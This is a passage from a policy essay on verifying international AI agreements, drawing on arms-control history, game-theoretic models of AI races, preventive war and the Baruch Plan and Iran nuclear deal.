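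The security requirement also tightens. With these numbers, an attack is worth 12 to an inspector who has been inside. Suppose it would have been worth 11 to one who had stayed outside, and the host can expect 7 if it refuses inspection.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds, per period | Detection probability needed | Combined claims (must not exceed 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 19.3 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 19.8 |
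| 0.3 | 71% | 20.3 |

In the last row, the deal fails even if the inspector can detect 71 per cent of cheating, because the two sides' payoffs from their best betrayals add up to more than the prize. If access had taught the inspector nothing of military use, an attack would still be worth 11, those payoffs would total 19.3, and a deal would be possible again.

At a chance of 0.4, the first requirement could be met only with a detection probability above 100 per cent, which seems to contradict the claim that perfect monitoring can always rescue a deal. Coe and Vaynman avoid the contradiction by assuming that periods are short, so that the host can't achieve much before the inspector sees and reacts. A period is thus roughly the time it takes to notice something and respond. A project with a 10 per cent chance of success each month has about a 27 per cent chance over three months, so a government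 that needs three months to respond in effect faces a much faster technology than one that needs a month.

The reassuring result about perfect monitoring depends on the deal leaving the inspector's ability to respond intact. For AI, this is a strong assumption. A training method may make a model far stronger within one inspection cycle, and the deal itself can slow the response. In the data-centre example, a laggard that has given up its crash programme may see the leader cheat, but it will be in a worse position to respond than if it had never signed.

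The model has no false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a high rate of them would also make deals harder to sustain, because a host that might be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. Inspectors of software would probably raise more false alarms than inspectors of missiles.

### Four tests from arms control

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is a stark example of why a state may refuse a rival's inspectors. American-led investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had kept the necessary experts, so cheating could have produced results quickly. American intelligence had already missed a great deal, including most of the biological weapons programme, which was discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.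 Washington therefore wanted very intrusive inspections. But it was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where Saddam lived, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard, so inspections could have revealed information that would help to overthrow him.

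The evidence that this fear drove Iraqi behaviour is rather good. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction took place at sites connected with Saddam's security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman also say that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. If the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, perfect inspections might not have satisfied it. Its campaign against him was also the reason the inspections were so dangerous to him.

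Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Germany's and Japan's later conduct made the naval treaties untenable. The treaties had no inspections, and the British Admiralty thought none were necessary for counting ships or measuring guns. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that intrusive supervision could police such limits, but Britain refused to accept it at home because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The French, whom Britain had promised to defend, were among those he least wanted to see it. Coe and Vaynman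 found little support in the records for a rival explanation, that states limited offensive weapons and kept defensive ones.

The other two tests each compare a failure with a later success. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. SALT I, signed in 1972, dropped the inspections and limited launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could count silos but couldn't see what was in them. (The appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, which makes the gap look longer than it was.) The comparison is imperfect because, according to a footnote in the appendix, a freeze in 1964 would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers, which might have been enough on its own to make Moscow refuse. A state or developer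 that is behind in AI would have the same objection to a freeze.

Satellites could not keep track of intermediate-range missiles, which moved on trucks. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. American officials gradually realised what Soviet inspectors might see if they had the same access. Officials joked about a "Fruit Loops" rule that would let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal factory, and the CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans settled for permanent monitoring at the exit of one production plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The 1987 treaty also allowed other inspections, but only at specified sites.

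Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him because they had come to think that the army was more concerned with avoiding embarrassment than with protecting the country from attack.

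This case fits the theory well, but it shows a weakness in how Coe and Vaynman test it. They measure the severity of the trade-off largely by what officials believed about it, and a leader who wants a treaty for other reasons may persuade himself that the risk is small. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power between the two rounds, clearly wanted a treaty. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and be blamed. A recorded refusal may therefore show only that the proposal was made in the expectation that it would be rejected.

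Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. They found the trade-off at work at least some of the time in each setting, but it did not cause all of this spending. States would have kept large forces under any realistic treaty, and some of the money went on arms that no one was negotiating about. The figure does show that the problem arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history, but it can't be used to estimate how often the trade-off matters elsewhere, because Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety.

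### When military and civilian uses look alike

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain much of the variation with two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to distinguish. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors will come across more unrelated secrets when it is widely used.

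They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, combat aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or on restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspection of a narrow activity | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

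Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Five of their cases fall into it, and the only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Nuclear technology avoids the dead zone even though the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Reactors and enrichment plants are few and separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspectors can examine them closely without learning much else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on industrial secrets in the nuclear sector, but they raised no wider military concerns.

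Limits on space weapons became harder to verify between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't such a weapon. Three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that disclosing information through inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

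The same framework gives a second explanation of SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had also changed. Early Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s the missiles were going into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could tell the two apart and attributed this to the visible differences. Both changes probably helped, but the second is more encouraging for AI because it suggests that states can make a technology easier to inspect by the way they build and deploy it.

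Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code, and they expect AI to spread so widely that inspecting one system would give insight into many others. They suggest that states regulate how governments use AI instead of which systems they possess, although a rival could then respond only after the damage was done.

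This forecast about AI is less well supported than their historical findings because it rests more on their theory than on comparable cases. Their data exclude any technology that can only be a component of a weapon or improve its performance, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as "an enabling technology". They also treat AI as a single thing, whereas a treaty might cover only one stage of its production.

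### What would an inspector of AI learn?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that a visit like those to the leader's ten data centres would reveal very little. An inspector using only human senses would see the building's layout, the number of chips and the connections between them. The superpowers accepted inspectors at more sensitive sites under the 1987 missile treaty.

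The visit would also prove very little, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or forecast the weather, and they look the same while doing it. To check a rule about training, a person or an automated system has to examine the computations. That can mean examining the software, the data, the algorithms and the model itself, which contain most of the secrets.

A thorough test may require direct access to a model, rather than just a visit to the machines that store it. An inspector with that access who managed to copy the weights would have the finished model. This risk is smaller for the many Chinese companies that publish their weights than for the leading American ones, which keep theirs secret.

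Training methods may be the hardest secret to protect. Security staff can stop an enormous file of weights from leaving a building, but a good engineer might remember the main idea of a better method. Harack and colleagues call algorithms potentially "extremely sensitive information". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the danger is that the inspector uses what it has learned to out-arm the host, without needing to attack anyone.

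A commercial data centre runs work for banks, hospitals and other companies, and an inspector who examined all of it could also learn about those customers' business. Similar worries about trade secrets led chemical companies to press for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government may be less concerned about this than about a military leak, but the companies that own the data centres will care a good deal.

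Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. An inspector might learn what they use it for, or how heavily they depend on it. An inspection could also show that a feared military AI programme is smaller than its reputation, the same kind of exposure that worried the Admiralty in the 1930s.

An inspection could reveal a data centre's physical weak points, such as the cables, cooling systems or power supplies that would be hardest to replace. It would not reveal a large data centre's location, because the building is visible from space. American analysts in 1963 thought the Soviet Union objected to inspectors mainly because they would collect information about targets. Harack and colleagues are not very worried about inspectors seeing building layouts, but they expect armed forces to resist revealing the location of every chip those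 forces rely on.

The harm from an inspection depends on how much it adds to what a rival already knows. Showing inspectors a secret that the rival's spies have already obtained does no further harm. It is often reasonable to assume that a rival already knows what the outside of a data centre looks like, but the owner of a new training method will hope that it is still secret.

A host can show that a declared data centre complies, but it is much harder to show that no undeclared one exists. The rival may then ask to visit military bases and intelligence sites, which could lead to a dispute like the one over UN inspectors' access to Saddam Hussein's palaces. Limits on the supply of chips can help, because each chip that inspectors account for leaves one fewer for a hidden project.

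A neutral inspectorate could in principle see everything and report only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would eliminate the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspectorate. But each side would have to believe that the inspectorate would report cheating and that it hadn't been infiltrated by the other side's spies, as the inspectorate in Iraq reportedly was.

### Can frontier training be kept apart?

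In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that control of AI in general would probably fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But they argue that control of superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could succeed. Training such a system would require the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian work. Since nobody has built one yet, no army or industry depends on one. States could protect most of their other secrets with fairly small precautions, such as keeping the training computers away from those that run military AI.

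They also think that states would tolerate some leakage because a race would be so dangerous. The model supports this part of the argument. In the worked example, with a 30 per cent chance of successful cheating, doubling the surplus from 2 to 4 cuts the required detection probability from 71 to about 14 per cent, if the host's payoff under punishment stays the same.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that cheating would be tempting. In their illustrative game, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. A state that races alone gets only 2, because it may start a war or lose control of what it builds, and the other state gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But a state confident that it could control a superintelligence would value racing alone much more highly. If it put that value above 10,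 it would want to cheat even on a rival it fully trusted, and close inspection would be needed again.

The case against separation starts with how companies now build AI. They train a general-purpose model, sell it, and use what they learn to train the next one, rather than developing superintelligence separately from commercial products. A forbidden training run might differ from a permitted one only in scale, and Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that scale could become an unreliable sign if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. As a precaution, Harack and colleagues assume that training can be spread this way, and they also allow for rapid progress in algorithms. They add that recent "reasoning" models depend more heavily on computing power during use, after training. An agreement might therefore have to cover the computers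 that serve customers and armies, which Katzke and Futerman hoped to leave alone.

Harack and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about feasibility. They estimate that even a middling AI system costs at least tens of millions of dollars to train, while a cyber weapon may need only a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. They object that Vaynman and Volpe never considered techniques that let a rival check a computation without seeing its contents. These techniques matter more because a government can separate much of what is secret, but not all of it, from what it opens to inspection. It can, at some expense, move its military work to other buildings and keep customers' data off the inspected machines. But it can't separate out its training methods, because an inspector checking the training has to examine something that depends on them.

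## How a failed bargain over AI could escalate to sabotage or war

When a state refuses a rival's inspectors, both sides usually go on arming. In AI the result could be worse, because a laggard that expects to lose the race permanently may prefer to wreck the leader's project while it still can.

The argument that a failed bargain over AI could lead to sabotage or war has four premises. A big enough lead in AI would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The laggard would see this coming. The leader's earlier promises would not bind it once it had that advantage. And a cyberattack or missile strike would stop the leader in time, with consequences the laggard could bear.

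The laggard in this argument fears how the leader would use its AI. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the new medicines and economic growth and leave other countries alone, almost any government would accept that rather than risk a nuclear war. Other states normally help enforce such a promise, since a government that breaks a treaty can lose trade and allies. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. It could also expel its rival's inspectors, and nobody could force it to let them back in. This is Powell's problem with about the largest shift in power imaginable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They think such a war is particularly plausible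 when the leading states can't credibly promise not to use their AI for domination.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the laggard's government values its independence at 100 and subjugation at 0. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of preserving its independence, but reduces its payoff by 30 whether or not it succeeds. If the attack fails, the leader subjugates the laggard. Attacking therefore has an expected value of 60 − 30 = 30. Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − D × R), where D is the chance that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and R is the chance that it then breaks its promises. If the laggard puts both at 0.9, waiting is worth only 19, so it attacks.

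It would wait if it put either chance at 70 per cent, because waiting would then be worth 37. It would also wait if an attack had only a 40 per cent chance of working, because attacking would then be worth 10. So the argument holds only if all its premises are fairly secure, and a promise can prevent an attack even when it is far from certain to be kept.

### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI is supposed to provide this advantage. AI systems would take over most labour, large groups of them would speed up research and economic growth, and the resulting wealth and technology would become military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the AI race could dominate the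 losers completely.

Katzke and Futerman grant the premise for the sake of argument and describe two conditions it would require. The leap in military capability would have to be very fast. If it were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see it coming and intervene early. The new AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it wouldn't risk losing a major American city to do so, and a lead in AI changes little while that remains true.

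In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, which depends on being able to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to do something like find and destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once. Destroying almost all of them isn't enough, because a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities. An attacker also can't rehearse the operation against the real target, so even a government with excellent software couldn't be sure it would work the first time.

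Pimpale (2026) takes the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large lead in AI could enable a state to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces with a nuclear strike. Military planners have long considered such a strike, and if it worked, it could start and finish a war between great powers within hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will get that far, but they accept that a state whose AI did undo deterrence would be unrivalled in its power to coerce others. Contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) weigh a change in the nuclear balance against another possibility, that AGI will mainly make destructive power available to more actors. If so, the leader and the laggard would have a common problem.

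In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects to the idea of a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he notes that someone still has to validate discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no state would suddenly become able to impose its will on everyone. This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI brings world domination within days. It is weaker against the bargaining argument, because small steps can add up to a dangerous shift if they come quickly enough. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, peace was possible when the rise was spread over ten rounds, but not when the same rise took five.

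The laggard's government will act on what it believes, even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right. A general who has just seen a rival's AI solve a problem that his own scientists thought impossible may not want to rely on his country's submarines staying safe.

### Would anyone see it coming, and would an attack work?

Katzke and Futerman think a country could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence, because a rival could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. If the rival's spies can steal the results, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little from racing. If they can't, the rival may attack. A state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals hadn't grasped what superintelligence would mean, could be misled about the state's progress, or thought they might win the race themselves. The last condition may hold now, with China close enough to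 believe it can catch up. But it depends on the race staying close, which leaves little time for safety.

Mazarr sees no sign so far that either government expects a moment of defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Trump's remark after the Shenzhen summit that whoever wins "SI" wins doesn't fit this picture well, though a slogan is weak evidence of what would lead a government to go to war.

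The premise about promises also has its critics. A state with overwhelming power might not want to oppress anyone, and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a liberal democracy might not interfere much with others. It would also be so rich that it could easily be generous. But American advocates of racing have made this harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote of "robust military superiority" for democracies and of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They also argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A laggard therefore has to consider whether the government that signs a promise will still be in power when the time comes to keep it. The promise would also offer no protection if the developers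 lost control of the system.

Katzke and Futerman think that a laggard might expect to keep an attack limited. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and count on both sides' fear of nuclear war to prevent escalation. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players faced no real consequences, so the game shows that this reasoning is easy to fall into but doesn't show how often leaders would follow it. Mazarr replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker that wanted only to ruin one training run might not need to hit hundreds, but it would delay its rival by only some months and would enrage it.

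Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conclude that the probability of a preventive war over advanced AI is low in absolute terms. They reason from the variables that push states towards preventive war, which is sensible, but their estimate of "low" is not based on an observed frequency. Even a small chance of war is serious between nuclear powers, and neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007.

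More surprisingly, they also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. On this view, the danger comes from the leader, which has a monopoly to protect and new means of protecting it. A laggard that let the leader's inspectors in to prove it had given up its crash programme would be showing its data centres to the state with the stronger motive to strike them.

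### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't trust the winner of an AI race to keep its promises, they may try to prevent anyone from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will do this. A state that sees its rival racing towards a "strategic monopoly" fears that the rival will either lose control of its AI or keep control and use it. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so it will disable the project before finding out which would happen. The rival expects this and doesn't try for a monopoly. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

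Sabotage can range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and the idea is that states should start with the milder options. Corrupting a training run is much less severe than bombing a building, and the victim may be able to tolerate it without going to war.

The scheme relies mainly on the threat of sabotage. Shared oversight plays a supporting role, since inspection helps keep a state from carrying out the threat by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI systems that would check a rival's project without revealing its secrets, as well as joint off-switches. The scheme's main attraction is that neither measure requires the lagging state to believe anything about how the leader would behave after winning. The scheme resembles Debs and Monteiro's argument about deterring visible arming.

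Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, make the fullest case against mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections in his own essay. They argue that there are too many targets and no obvious threshold for attacking them. Nobody knows which model, or which week of training, would be the last safe moment to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. A state that reached superintelligence unnoticed could then use it to block the attack. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because peace between the superpowers depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends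 on both sides being ready to strike first.

The objection about targets is the easiest to answer, because the lower rungs of the ladder don't require hundreds of strikes. The objection about thresholds is harder. A somewhat vague threshold can still deter, because whoever is ahead may stay well below it if they don't know exactly where it is. But commercial laboratories improve their models all the time, and staying well below the threshold would mean giving up products that their customers already expect. Two governments could instead agree on a specific threshold, such as the size limit in the data-centre example, and treat sabotage as the penalty for crossing it. MAIM would then enforce an inspection deal rather than replace one, and it would face the same transparency–security trade-off.

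In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war in a similar standoff as high and the risk of misuse by terrorists and criminals as low. They think the standoff stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects and can also sabotage them. Both are fairly easy now because training uses many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let a rival's spies in.

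Under MAIM, a well-protected data centre is a danger. Mazarr takes the opposite view. So do Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend parts of that ecosystem so that no attacker could hope to get away with a strike. He also proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, but admits that they trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem on their own.

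Resilience reduces the temptation to attack. In the numerical example, cutting an attack's chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent was enough to do so. But hiding sites from a rival's missiles also hides them from its inspectors. Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing some of its own, and if China does the same, both will know less.

### When both sides would rather hold back

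Katzke and Futerman share these fears but reach a different conclusion. They think racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that neither side would want to race alone. The usual model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this version to argue against it. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
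|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma: first state holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: first state races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Trust dilemma: first state holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Trust dilemma: first state races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the trust dilemma, the game behind Katzke and Futerman's earlier payoffs, a state does better by racing only if the other state is racing too. So if each state is sure the other will hold back, both will hold back even without a penalty for racing. (Katzke and Futerman's printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but their text makes clear that they meant this state to do worst.)

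Katzke and Futerman explain why such states might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it regards as equally bad. It will build, because that seems less risky. If inspections cut its estimate of the chance that China will build one from 20 per cent to 5, the United States would be safer holding back. With the original estimates, it would also be safer holding back if racing had more than about an 11 per cent chance of provoking a ruinous war.

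Oversight is therefore central to this approach, because fear of the other side's project is the main driver of the race. Other work suggests that either game is possible. In December 2025, RAND's newsletter described a study as finding that a prisoner's dilemma could arise between Washington and Beijing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and the loss of human control, could create conditions for cooperation.

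But these payoffs may change. If researchers learn in the third year of an agreement how to control a superintelligence reliably, racing alone becomes more attractive, and the trust dilemma can turn into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give a decent answer to the claim that states must race now, but not to the commitment problem, which begins when the payoffs change.

### Does openness calm or alarm?

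*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which knowing more about a rival can do harm, whereas so far it has seemed to help. Two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

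Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η ("enmity") measures how much it minds losing. The race's decisiveness is m. When m is 0, the outcome is pure luck, and when m is very large, the slightest lead in performance settles it.

The model compares three situations, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rival's. When states know both, those far apart have little reason to cut safety, since the laggard can't win by doing so and the leader doesn't need to, but those close together cut it drastically. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9 and a gap of 0.09, the safety level is 0.1, so the winner has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster.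 That chance falls to 50 per cent with a gap of 0.45 and to zero with a gap of 0.9 or more.

The value of m determines which effect is larger. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When m is about 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. States that don't know their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

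Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Inspectors would have calmed that race. But the Soviet launch of the first satellite in 1957 revealed a real, narrow lead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project that he had not been hurrying. The paper also uses South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of secrecy keeping a close race calm, which fits poorly because South Africa was never close to the superpowers. All these cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

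Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one, as much work on AI models does, and when states expect fast progress. If the United States and China are also hostile and close in capability, telling each exactly how advanced the other is could make both less careful.

The disaster in this model is an accident, and neither state can attack the other. A 2016 model by Bas and Coe, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, is more relevant to attacks. In it, a strong state gets unreliable signals about a weaker state's arms programme. The strong state's estimate of how soon the programme will finish predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of the programme does.

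Under the earlier assumptions, learning a rival's true lead can cause an attack. Suppose the laggard thinks the leader is equally likely to be close to a decisive strategic advantage (D = 0.9) or far from it (D = 0.1), and still expects a winner to break its promises nine times in ten. Waiting is worth 55 to the laggard and attacking is worth 30, so it waits. If it sends in inspectors and they report that the leader is far from an advantage, waiting is worth 91. If they report that the leader is close, waiting is worth only 19, and the laggard attacks. Inspections therefore raise the chance of war from zero to 50 per cent. They can also lower it. A laggard that was already 90 per cent sure that the leader was close would attack without inspections, and inspections would reduce the chance of war from certainty to 90 per cent.

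Telling governments about AI in general raises a similar worry, which the newsletter Import AI draws from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper. If leaders are more likely to attack when they believe AGI is powerful, explaining its power to them may raise the risk of war. But keeping them ignorant is hardly a workable policy, since they would probably learn the truth later, at a worse moment. In the numerical example, openness is harmful when it reveals that a rival is nearly finished. Inspections that begin while both sides are far from finishing would mostly be reassuring, and would leave time to bargain over any worrying findings.

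## Inspection agreements that states refused or abandoned

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was three years away from testing its first. If inspections are most reassuring while a rival is far from finishing a weapon, this should have been a good time to arrange them, but talks on the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, had deadlocked by the end of the year. Two later agreements did come into force. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying. Russia stopped inspections under New START, its treaty with the United States, while promising to respect the treaty's limits.

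### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

Early in 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone couldn't keep atomic energy peaceful, because a government could divert material from a legal plant. They proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the factories that made bomb material. Any such factory run by a national government would then be a violation, which is much easier to detect than the misuse of a permitted factory. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

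Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. In his version the controls came first, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium. Once they were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge, but he gave no date for this. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every state would destroy its bombs within three months of a ban and the detailed controls would come later. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the commission could not impose it.

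Under Baruch's proposed sequence, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and factories, giving American bombers a list of targets, while the United States still had the bomb and could halt the process at any stage. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed and then had to hope that Moscow would let the inspectors in. The Soviet risk was somewhat greater, because the locations of factories could not be made secret again once revealed, whereas the United States could scrap its nine bombs and still have the people who knew how to build more. This suggests that the United States could have accepted the risk of disarming earlier than it offered to. Alternating small steps might also have helped, though with only nine bombs the United States could have offered few of them.

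A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, so the knowledge promised at the end was worth little to him. He may have wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country shouldn't throw away its "gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the advisers' study, thought the demand about the veto would almost guarantee a Soviet refusal. A dispute over who goes first can also conceal that neither side wants an agreement.

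### Iran gives way first

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) required Iran to act before the others lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (a bomb needs about 90 per cent), to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to take out of service about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. It also accepted close inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Most of the limits would end after ten or fifteen years. Iran shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed these steps, and the other governments lifted their sanctions the same day.

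The negotiators worried most that Iran would cheat and that Russia or China would then protect it in the Security Council. They therefore included a "snapback" clause, which let any party to the deal report a serious violation. The old UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Since a permanent member could veto that vote, it could bring the sanctions back alone. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto in such cases, whereas snapback let the accuser use it. Iran had no comparable protection if another party left, and its only remedy was to stop complying as well.

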